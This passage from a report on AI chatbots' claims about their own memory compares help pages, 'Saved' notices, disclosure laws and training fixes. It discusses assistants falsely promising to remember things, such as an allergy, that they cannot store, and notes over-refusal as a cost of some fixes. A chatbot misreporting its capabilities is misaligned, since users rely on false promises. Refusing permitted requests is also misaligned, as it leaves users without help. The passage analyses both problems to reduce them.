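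OpenAI's help page has similar gaps. It suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer is another self-report that the user would have to check. It also says that turning memory off does not stop limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, so the claim "Memory is off, so nothing from your other chats can affect this one" would be slightly too strong.

A memory page shows what is stored now, but not how it got there. Ikeda and Ishikawa explain that Lita's users could list its notes about them, but could not see the history of what it had written and discarded. The users had no way to discover that Lita's merging process had never run.

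Another objection is that users ignore notices. Tang and colleagues did not test any, so their results don't show how much notices help. Help pages are probably the weakest form of disclosure, because users who believe a promise have no reason to check it. Even with "Memory updated" notices, users may easily overlook that none appears when the assistant makes a false promise.

Software could instead check the logs after every request to remember something and display "Saved" or "Nothing saved". This would need less accuracy than rewriting, since "Nothing saved" is harmless after a message that wasn't such a request. ChatGPT would need different wording, such as "Nothing saved yet", because it also creates memories in the background from past chats.

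### What the law requires

The best-known disclosure rules for chatbots require companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but not to list what it can do.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed in 2025, requires a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must repeat this at least every three hours. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, but the notice need not mention memory. New York's law on AI companions also requires regular reminders that the user is not communicating with a human.

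Other parts of the AI Act require disclosures about abilities, but mainly to businesses. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Providers of high-risk systems must give similar information to the organisations that use those systems. A general-purpose model's provider could meet its duty without knowing whether a shop has connected a memory store to a chatbot built on the model.

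Data protection law comes closer to requiring companies to disclose that they store data. Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that collect personal data from someone to tell that person why they are using it, who will receive it, and how long they will keep it or how they will decide that. A company can provide all of this in a privacy policy without changing what the chatbot writes.

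Consumer protection law generally forbids misleading customers, so it may apply to the chatbot's own statements. The Texas investigations into chatbots that promised confidentiality relied on this reasoning. But a company could display every required AI notice while its chatbot still promised to remember an allergy that it had no way to store.

### Training compared with disclosure

Training and disclosure work best together because they fix different parts of the problem. The facts about a deployment change too often to train into the model. Anthropic's release notes, for example, list six changes to Claude's memory between September 2025 and August 2026.

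Facts in the system prompt help only if the model uses them. The small models still failed on more than half of memory requests even when told in the system prompt that they did not remember past conversations. A developer can train a model to apply such facts, and the operator can keep them accurate. If the model still makes a mistake, the system can show the user a notice, based on the logs, of what happened.

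| Approach | What it can fix | What it costs | When the deployment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on fixed facts | Errors about things that stay true, such as who made the model | Examples and a training run | Facts about memory or tools can become false until the developer retrains the model |
| Training to use the context | False claims and false denials when the context contains the facts, and possibly missing tool calls | Examples from many setups, plus tests for over-refusal | Still works if the prompt is accurate and the model understands the new tools |
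| Facts in the system prompt | Errors caused by missing information | A few lines of text | Software can update the lines automatically |
| Instructions in the system prompt | Most promises that the system cannot keep | More over-refusal | The operator needs new instructions for new tools |
| Checking and rewriting replies | Failures that the checker recognises, but not the missing tool call | Extra model calls and some false alarms | The checker needs a description of the new setup |
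| Notices and memory pages | The user's mistaken belief, even if the reply is wrong | Design work, and users may not look | They stay accurate if software builds them from the settings and logs |
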